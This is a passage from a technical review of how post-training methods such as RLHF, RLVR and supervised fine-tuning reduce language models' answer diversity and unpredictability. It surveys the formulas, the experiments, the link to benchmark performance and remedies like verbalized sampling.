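If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a model starts out answering 7 three times as often as 3, and earns one point for any valid number. At the optimum it still answers 7 three times as often as 3, and only invalid answers become rarer. Ansari's measure ignores invalid answers, so this kind of training, carried to its optimum, would have left the measure unchanged and cannot explain why tuned models were so much further from uniform.

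Differences in reward have a large effect because an answer's probability depends exponentially on its reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.3, then at β = 0.1 the higher-reward answer becomes exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the other, a split of about 95 to 5. The table shows the effect of the same gap at other values of β.

| β | Better answer | Other answer |
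|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the last row of the table, the less rewarded answer appears about once in 22,000 replies.

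### When the optimum has one dominant answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out when this optimum gives high probability to all the high-reward answers. They conclude that it doesn't under common settings, so a model can lose variety even if training reaches the optimum.

One such setting is a weak penalty combined with rewards that differ slightly. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Another is equal rewards combined with very unequal starting probabilities. For example, when RLVR gives one point for any correct solution, a correct but unusual solution stays as rare, relative to the usual one, as it was before training. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because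 β drops out of the formula when the rewards are equal.

Two good answers end up equally likely only if the reward gap exactly offsets the difference in their starting probabilities:

R(*b*) − R(*a*) = β [log π_ref(*a*) − log π_ref(*b*)].

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, while a better answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. The two are equally likely when β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.132. At β = 0.15 the familiar answer is 1.3 times as likely as the better one, and at β = 0.05 the better one is 22 times as likely. The value of β mostly determines which answer dominates, and both remain common only within a fairly narrow range of β.

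The penalty in these formulas is the reverse KL divergence. Some researchers had hoped to preserve variety with the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions and heavily penalizes a model for neglecting answers that the reference model often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

π(*y*) = β π_ref(*y*) / (Λ − R(*y*)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again leave the odds unchanged. With unequal rewards the forward version is gentler, and turns the 95 to 5 split above into 86 to 14. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction of the divergence matters less than the rewards, the starting probabilities and β. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes the opposite view for RLVR, arguing that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to keep a model's answers varied. Both positions are compatible with the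 formulas, since the forward version keeps more of the less rewarded answers but does nothing for rare answers that are equally good.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

If small differences in reward matter so much, a slight and consistent preference among raters could be enough to narrow a model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a base model's log-probability to measure how typical a text is, and write the reward as

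R(*y*) = R_true(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*),

where R_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) In the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref(*y*)), which is π_ref(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^γ × exp(R_true(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises the starting probabilities to a power above one and rescales them. Suppose a base model choosing from 1 to 10 gives 7 a probability of 15% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine numbers. A power of 2 raises the probability of 7 to 22%, a power of 5 to 53% and a power of 10 to 92%. With β = 0.1, a power of 5 requires an α of only 0.4.

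To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model gave the higher probability also tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. When an answer's advantage in typicality rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical correction for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

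These results show that raters prefer text to which base models assign higher probability, but they do not show that this preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organization or relevance, and a clearer answer may also be more probable. This objection applies more strongly to a second test, which did not control for correctness. In that test, five base models scored pairs of answers from four preference datasets and gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred answers.

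The estimate of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average equals 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. γ is then only 1.03 with β = 0.1, but 3.9 with β = 0.001. For a one-token answer the two measures are the same, and γ would be 6.7 with β = 0.1, enough to raise the probability of answering 7 from 15% to 71%. But HelpSteer's raters judged written answers, and nobody has shown that they would prefer one random number to another as strongly.

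Another test is whether raising the sampling temperature undoes the change. Raising probabilities to the power 5 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. For one-token answers of equal quality, sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 5 would therefore restore the base model's odds exactly. West and Potts found that raising the temperature did not restore them. They tried temperatures only up to 3 and gave the base model a different prompt, but the result suggests that post-training did more than sharpen the original distribution.

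### Common answers get larger updates

Models can also lose variety when graders score the answers equally. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with one point for either number in the right format and none for anything else. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. According to the formula, the odds of 1 to 2 should have stayed the same. Instead, in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. That number was usually 1, which the model had preferred before training, but some runs ended with 2.

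Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that depends on how training proceeds. They consider a model that has a separate score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax. If training follows the gradient of expected reward with no KL penalty, each score changes at the rate *p* × *a*. Here *p* is the answer's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The odds between answers *i* and *j* therefore change according to

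d/dt log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

If both have the same positive advantage, the more common answer gains faster, which makes it more common still.

For example, suppose a model answers 7 in 50% of replies, 3 in 20% and something invalid in 30%, and a grader gives one point for either number. If we follow the equation until only 1% of replies are invalid, the share of 7s rises to 90% and the share of 3s falls to 9%. The odds of 7 over 3 rise from 2.5 to 1 to 10 to 1, even though both numbers earn the same reward. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the odds would still be 2.5 to 1.

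The process concentrates a model's answers only if some answers earn less reward than others, and it slows down as those worse answers disappear. If every possible answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that this process makes collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their argument also describes a simplified model, since a real network's weights affect many answers at once.

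A KL penalty, which penalizes differences from the reference model, also changes the training dynamics. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes RLVR with a grader that sometimes makes mistakes. Without a penalty, the share of wrong answers moves towards 0 or 1, but any KL penalty creates a stable balance between those extremes. The analysis covers the balance between right and wrong answers, not between different right ones.

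Experiments nevertheless show the kind of collapse that Sinha and colleagues describe. They trained a model to move through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, using GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others in the same group. Even with a bonus for varied choices, the model ended up in the same region most of the time. Chance adds to the effect in real training because a model learns from a limited number of sampled answers. An answer that happens to appear more often in early batches can gain a lead and keep it, which might explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' models ended with 2.

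Reinforcement learning doesn't always have such a strong effect. GX-Chen and colleagues also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on conversations from real users, then counted how many different answers it gave to open-ended requests. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, with a standard error of about 0.25. However, the answers became somewhat closer in meaning.

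### Imitating too few examples

The reward-based explanations can't account for narrowing during SFT, which uses no rewards. SFT has the same objective as pretraining, so with enough representative examples it should teach a model the right frequencies. In practice, most prompts appear in the data with only one example answer. Taken alone, such a prompt has the lowest loss when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that training on such data quickly pushes a model towards one path even when others would also be correct.

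Similar prompts with different answers counteract this, as long as the data contains enough of them. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to small, carefully selected datasets, because models trained on them overlearn the dominant patterns and neglect rare ones. If the examples are too alike, even a model that imitates them perfectly will give a narrow range of answers. This may have happened to the Olmo 3 Think models, whose examples came from just two other models.

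Imperfect learning has a particular effect when the target is uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt are the same, which is Σ *q*(*y*)² for a model with probabilities *q*. If the target is *n* equally likely answers and the model gives no others, then

Σ *q*(*y*)² = 1/*n* + Σ (*q*(*y*) − 1/*n*)².

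The last term is never negative, so any error makes answers repeat more often. For example, a model that should choose evenly from the whole numbers 0 to 10 might answer 7 half the time and split the rest evenly among the other ten. Two of its answers would then match 27.5% of the time instead of 9.1%.

When the target distribution is uneven, a model's errors can make its answers too varied or too concentrated. If a model should answer A 90% of the time but does so only 80% of the time, its answers are too varied, and 68% of pairs match instead of 82%. Skobelev and colleagues saw both kinds of error when they trained small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

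They also fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. Before training on human solutions to programming problems, some models were more repetitive than people and others more varied. Training moved both groups towards the human level. Whether SFT narrows a model's answers therefore depends on whose answers the model imitates and how many it sees.

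### Planning a long answer

Predictability may also help a model write a long, coherent answer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF models rely on "implicit blueprints", which are phrases that appear in nearly every answer a model gives to the same prompt, with more varied text in between.

The researchers took 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF versions of Llama 2. They used stricter sampling for the base model, so that both models' answers had a similar overall variety of phrases. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. These shared phrases often came in the same order. The base model's answers had no such structure.

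Li and colleagues argue that randomness makes planning difficult. Each token is a chance for the text to go wrong, and later tokens build on earlier mistakes. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing the answer, about 61% of 500-token answers stay on track, but if the chance is 1 in 100, fewer than 1% do. A model that favours familiar phrases is more likely to finish well and earn a high reward.

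RLHF models became very confident mainly when continuing their own text. Their most likely token then had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for base models. On text written by people, RLHF models spread probability over slightly more tokens than base models did. They were also worse than base models at predicting ordinary documents and even chat data, and remained worse after further training on the same kinds of text.

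This evidence shows that the models' answers share a structure, but not that the models plan ahead. Li and colleagues predicted the next few tokens of an answer from the model's internal state more accurately for an RLHF model than for a base model, but more repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model plans. *What's the plan?* provides more direct evidence of planning, from experiments that changed a model's rhymes by altering its internal state. But planning doesn't require giving the same answer every time, since a writer can choose a rhyme at random and then plan the line around it.

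Blueprints explain similar stories and essays better than they explain repeated numbers. An answer of 7 has no later text to plan, so avoiding the other numbers doesn't make it more coherent. At most, a tendency toward predictable text might carry over from long answers to short ones.

### Why would a favorite number change?

If post-training only sharpened a base model's probabilities, the tuned model would keep the same favorite answer, because raising probabilities to a power above one never changes their order. The updates that Sinha and colleagues describe also preserve the order when the answers earn equal rewards, apart from the effects of chance. This fits the results for choosing a number from 1 to 10, where base and tuned models mostly prefer 7. It doesn't explain Ansari's results for 1 to 30, where the favorite usually changed. Qwen3-1.7B's favorite, for example, changed from 17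 to 15.

Unequal rewards could cause such a change. Suppose the base model answers "17" 18% of the time and "15" 3% of the time. To make 15 99 times as likely as 17, training has to multiply the odds of 15 over 17 by 594, which takes a reward gap of 0.64 at β = 0.1 or 0.064 at β = 0.01. There is no evidence that anyone rewarded 15 over 17, though a reward model could score 15 higher by accident.

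SFT is a simpler explanation in some cases. If another model wrote the training examples, SFT could teach the model to pick that other model's most common number instead of its own, and later training could make the new number even more common. OLMo-2's sampling already became less accurate during SFT, before preference tuning. Its developers have released the model from each stage, so researchers could check when its most common number changes.

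Differences in the prompts may also explain part of the change. Sharpening acts on a model's probabilities given the training prompt, which normally includes the chat template. Ansari's base models had no template. A base model that prefers 17 without the template might already prefer 15 with it, in which case tuning would not have changed its favorite. Running the base models with the tuned models' prompts would show whether this happened.

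The reward calculations all describe how training on a prompt changes the answers to that same prompt. But few post-training examples are likely to ask for random numbers, so much of the change probably carries over from other tasks. For instance, training on thousands of mathematics problems with one right answer could make a model more certain in general. The calculations do not predict which number a model will choose after training on other tasks.

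Aligned models avoid repeats in lists of random numbers, which also suggests a cause other than sharpening. Raters could have caused this by preferring lists without repeats, since people often think repeated numbers look less random. Only 0.15% of truly random lists of ten numbers from 0 to 10 contain no repeats, so at β = 0.1, their reward would need to be about 0.65 higher than that of other lists for training to raise their share to half. No one has tested whether raters or reward models have this preference, but it would be easy to ask them to compare lists with and without repeats.

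## Is there a general trade-off with benchmark performance?

Probably not. Several popular training recipes raise benchmark scores and also make models less unpredictable, but there is little evidence that a model has to give up one to get the other. Three different claims are easy to confuse:

- Some training recipes make models less unpredictable.
- Models with higher benchmark scores tend to be less unpredictable.
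- No training method could produce a model that is good at both.

The results for random numbers and stated distributions support the claim about recipes. A link with benchmark scores appears in only some groups of models. The claim that no method could do both is much stronger, because a single counterexample would refute it.

### Ten models on a leaderboard

West and Potts compared their results with the models' scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models on standard tests. The base models did best at generating random numbers and playing games but had lower leaderboard scores than the aligned models. West and Potts say this suggests a possible "fundamental trade-off" between the two sets of skills, but they leave the question open.

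The plot has only ten points, for five versions of Llama 3.1, each in two sizes. Post-training changed both scores at once, so the pattern would appear even if neither ability interfered with the other. Suppose every aligned model received both mathematics training, which raises the leaderboard score, and separate training on examples in a uniform style, which makes answers more alike. The plot would look the same, but developers could drop the style examples without lowering the leaderboard score.

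Each version comes in two sizes. Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so if there were a general trade-off, the larger size should do worse at tasks that require unpredictability. In the games, this was true only of Llama-Instruct, but every version was worse at picking single random numbers at the larger size.

### Does the pattern hold for other models?

Across model families, the link is loose. General ability was a poor guide to UnpredictaBench scores, for example.

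d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for a link using ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. In one task, the model has to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. The measure of diversity is

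1 − Σ *q*_c²,

where *q*_c is the share of the model's correct answers that use solution *c*. This is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem differ. It is 0 if the model always finds the same solution and 0.5 if it splits evenly between two.

Neither accuracy nor model size reliably predicted diversity when d'Aliberti and colleagues plotted GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Comparing only the extremes does suggest a trade-off. Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved 99.1% of the problems at the first three of five difficulty levels, with an average diversity of 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.570 but solved only 27.3% of its problems.

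Another test of the link is to compare models that are equally accurate. Two of the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One was the Think model with its reasoning switched off. The other had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its correct answers were twice as varied. Accuracy did not determine variety, at least for these two models.

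### The alignment tax

Researchers first worried about the opposite trade-off, that alignment would lower benchmark scores. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic discussed an "alignment tax", a possible loss of ability when developers make a model more helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues reported such a loss in 2022, when their RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and their contractors liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

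Shapira and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the loss of variety. They also cite research showing that base models beat aligned ones on some reasoning benchmarks, and that post-training can make models less well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match their accuracy less closely. So post-training can reduce both variety and benchmark scores, rather than trading one for the other.

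### Predicting how people behave

The March 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues covers far more models than West and Potts's plot, but it tests whether models can predict people's decisions, not whether the models themselves are unpredictable.

The decisions come from four families of games. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale. In negotiation, the players haggle over the price of a single item. The fourth family is ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. The table counts the pairs in which each kind of model predicted people's decisions better, after Shapira and colleagues removed pairs with unreliable predictions.

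| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-move games | 81 | 13 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models did better when there was no history to consider, though their leads in the first rounds of persuasion and negotiation were small enough to be due to chance. From the second round on, base models were far ahead, by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

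Shapira and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing normative theories, which describe how people should act, from descriptive ones, which describe how they do act. Raters reward fair and cooperative answers, so alignment may train a model to predict that people will behave that way. When people play a game only once, their choices are fairly close to the textbook solution (a correlation of 0.62). Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and build reputations, and a model that predicts approved behavior predicts their choices badly.

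Post-training is unlikely to have simply damaged the aligned models, because general damage would have hurt their predictions everywhere, including where they succeeded. The base models' advantage also grew with model size, so using larger models doesn't seem to fix the problem. In bargaining, base models' correlation with people's choices exceeded that of aligned models by a median of 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

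The people in all four families were playing against language models or moves generated by one, so they may behave differently against other humans. The study also doesn't relate prediction to benchmark scores. It shows that alignment improves some predictions and worsens others, which is a trade-off between two kinds of knowledge about people. Shapira and colleagues think this trade-off may be inherent in current methods that train on a single reward, but they don't argue that every possible method would have it.

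### Do aligned models contain fewer points of view?

When models are used to simulate a population, the simulated people need to differ from each other in consistent ways, which random variation alone can't provide. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) call this conceptual diversity in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They tested it in pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using different prompts and temperatures to simulate different people.

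In one task, each simulated person named the color they most associated with a word, and did so twice for each of 199 words. If the two colors from one person differ as much as colors from two different people, the population may share a single, vague association. If each person is consistent but people disagree, there are real individual differences. The score for a word is

*d* = (1/*S*) Σ |internal − population| / √2,

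where *S* is the number of people, "internal" is the distance between one person's two colors, and "population" is the distance between that person's colors and other people's. Real people scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored well below that. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower than models without preference tuning.

The other task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of a word. Among real people, this probability averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference tuning lowered this probability in models by about 8 percentage points, and only a few models without it reached the human level. The models also did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

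The simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people do. But they rarely formed groups with a shared view, so most of the variation was noise. A model could therefore be very hard to predict and still simulate a population poorly.

The study is subtitled "Alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity", but it tests only what preference tuning adds to models that have already been instruction-tuned, which Murthy and colleagues call non-aligned. It does not compare base models with aligned ones, because the only base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that they left it out. The study has three complete pairs of models for colors and four for concepts, and one pair, based on Google's Gemma, did not follow the general pattern. Murthy and colleagues suggest a trade-off between value alignment and diversity, but they measured only diversity.

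### How much of the lost variety was error?

Some of the variety that post-training removes comes from wrong answers, and losing it is an improvement. For example, a base model that gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones looks more varied than an aligned model that gives sixteen correct ones.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains most of the apparent loss when models answer open-ended questions. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 broader ones, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" The word overlap between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the others.

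However, the chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the others, so one chat answer could include points that the base model spread over several answers. Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge how much of each base answer the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Information missing from the chat answer usually came from unhelpful base answers. On controversial questions, base answers mostly argued for either yes or no, while chat answers usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

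They also found that the base model could imitate the chat model without further training when its prompt contained worked examples and a summary of the chat model's answer. On the broader questions, the closest of five attempts had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. Taking the best of five attempts overstates how close a typical attempt would be. Still, the result suggests that alignment mostly selects from what the base model could already write.

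This defense of alignment doesn't work for random numbers or games. A model that can present both sides of an argument in one answer still has to choose a single move in each round of rock-paper-scissors. When a model is asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, every choice is equally correct, so moving most of the probability to 7 doesn't remove errors.

For tasks with answers that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of Olmo 3's loss of variety came from losing wrong answers. They calculated the average difference in meaning among all 16 of a model's answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If post-training lowered the average from 0.30 to 0.10 for all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 for correct ones, the drop for correct answers would be half the total drop, and they would count that half as genuine narrowing.

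| Test | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Both sides are therefore partly right, to a degree that depends on the task. The exact shares are less certain than they look. A base model produces two or more correct answers on fewer problems, probably the easier ones, so the comparison may involve partly different problems. The measure of meaning may also miss differences between programs that do the same thing in different ways.

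ModeBench avoids the second of these difficulties by identifying each solution exactly. In 14 of 15 comparisons, RLVR made Qwen2.5-3B's correct solutions less diverse. On the Python task, one run cut the number of problems the model solved in more than one way from 73 of 128 to 22. Even the best models repeat solutions on this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a correct coloring in all eight attempts at each of 128 network problems but used only 1.16 different colorings per problem on average. When d'Aliberti and colleagues asked it 512 times per problem, it still missed many known solutions.

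### Some tuned models are too varied

A model can also be too varied, if variety can include errors. In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues compared programs by four instruction-tuned models with programs that people had submitted for the same problems. The average similarity between two programs from the same model ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human figure. Compared with people, both of Google's Gemma models were too repetitive, and both of Alibaba's Qwen models were too varied.

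The Qwen result shows that instruction-tuned models don't always write less varied programs than people, but the extra variety may not be useful. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' variety could come from programs that would fail the tests.

### Many attempts at one problem

Variety helps when a model can try a problem many times and a program can pick out a correct answer. The final Instruct version of Olmo 3 solved 81.2% of HumanEval's programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 87.7% for the Think version. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved more than Think, 98.2% to 95.7%.

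Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts pass@*k*. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* per attempt, then

pass@*k* = the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all problems.

*Pass@k* has been central to a dispute about RLVR since April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that RLVR models do better than their base models on the first attempt but worse when both have many attempts. It concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and that the range of problems it can solve often shrinks as training continues. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a project called ProRL concluded instead that longer training can make some previously unsolvable problems solvable.

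Training can raise a model's success rate on most problems and still reduce the share it solves when given many attempts at each. Suppose a model solves each of ten hard problems in 1% of attempts, and training raises this to 20% for nine of them but lowers it to zero for the tenth. The average success rate per attempt rises from 1% to 18%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the original model would solve 92% of the problems on average and the trained model 90%.

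In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) tested whether the published reversals are statistically reliable. Yang required statistical evidence both that the RLVR model was ahead with few attempts and that it was behind with more. Of nine public models, including four that the 2025 study had used as evidence, only one met this standard. It did so narrowly, and it no longer met the standard after a correction for testing several models.

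Limits on answer length had distorted many of the comparisons, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its RLVR version, and there was no reversal. A statistically clear reversal appeared at 32,000 tokens, where few answers were cut short.

Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems, the longer limit and 128 attempts per problem. Two RLVR models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model between about 11 and 63 attempts. One was ProRL's own model, so training that makes new problems solvable can still lower the total number solved if the model can no longer solve others. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

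The losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which is a clear case of harmful narrowing.

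All four models in this cleaner test started from models that had already been trained to reason, so they were not compared with true base models. Yang also trained several versions of one math-focused base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four reinforcement-learning versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts. The version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout, so post-training does not necessarily reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

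Other recent results are also mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. The released models improved mostly because they finished within the token limit more often and a larger share of their finished answers were correct. Problems that the starting model never solved added at most 2.1 percentage points. However, each model had only eight attempts per problem, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of attempts.

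*AuXSpec* (November 2026) reported a clear case of reinforcement learning widening a model's range. A 27-billion-parameter model had to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, it solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. The earlier version had been through SFT, so this is another comparison between two aligned models.

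The difference may depend on how often the starting model succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RLVR learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Training on easier problems first could make success on the harder ones possible. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described whether RLVR teaches new abilities as an open question. The results so far show that losing rare solutions is common but not inevitable.

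### Could one model do both?

In principle, a model can be certain about some questions and random about others, because its probabilities depend on the prompt. It could answer 391 almost every time someone asks for 17 × 23 and still give each number from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11 when asked to pick one at random.

Skobelev and colleagues prove a related result. Let *C* be the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match, *p* the distribution that a model should learn and *q* the one it has learned. Then

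|*C*(*p*) − *C*(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

The KL divergence on the right measures how much worse the model predicts the target than a perfect model would. If the divergence is 0.01, the probability of a match can be wrong by at most 0.1. Imitating the target well makes a model consistent when there is one right answer and varied when the target is varied, so the same training objective can teach both.

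Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on survey answers, and after about 3,000 examples the models came within 10% of the human rate of matching answers. Skobelev and colleagues did not check whether the models kept their other abilities. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that a modified form of RLVR increased both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions in three small models. This is a counterexample, at least on ModeBench's tasks, to the claim that no method can improve both.

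Combining the two may still be difficult because one network handles every prompt. Training that concentrates a model's probability on one answer to a mathematics problem could also concentrate it on one number when the model is asked for a random one. But more training in a skill doesn't always have this effect. The extra pretraining on code that produced Qwen2.5-Coder did not make its sampling worse.

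To test this directly, researchers could train several copies of one base model on mathematics, varying the data and the reward. They could then take the copies with the same mathematics score and compare how they choose random numbers and play games. If some copies remained as unpredictable as the base model, the loss of unpredictability in the others would come from the data or reward used in training, not from their improvement at mathematics.

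## Can unpredictability be restored without undoing alignment?

Unpredictability can be partly restored. Several methods make aligned models' answers much more varied, and a few do so with little or no loss on standard benchmarks. But most of the evidence is about diversity. Fewer researchers have checked whether the answers then follow a stated distribution, and only one of the remedies below has been tested against opponents trying to guess the model's next move.

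A remedy has to restore the property the user needs, whether diversity, distributional fidelity or unpredictability, and preserve answer quality and benchmark scores. Raising the temperature does neither well, because it adds nonsense and, according to research that Karouzos and colleagues cite, cannot recover the variety lost in training.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed it to get around the typicality bias that they blame for mode collapse. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. A program can then draw one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If they are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, a random number of 0.62 between 0 and 1 picks the third joke, which covers the range from 0.55 to 0.75. To get stranger jokes, the user can ask for ones with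 a probability below 10%.

The idea is that an aligned model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with a familiar joke and a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied list. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution of US states, its average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, while direct requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas. A user who wants each of the 50 states to come up equally often needs a different distribution.

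Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, helped larger models more, and did not reduce factual accuracy or safety.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on two aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 100 story prompts, a diversity score based on differences in meaning rose from about 30 to between 41 and 42. Quality, judged by other language models, rose from 36 to between 40 and 42 out of 100.

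Asking the model for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with up to 20 answers per list, GPT-4o covered 67% of the possible answers with the plain request and 62% with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 67% with either method. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling therefore seems to come from writing several answers in one reply, where the model can avoid repeating itself.

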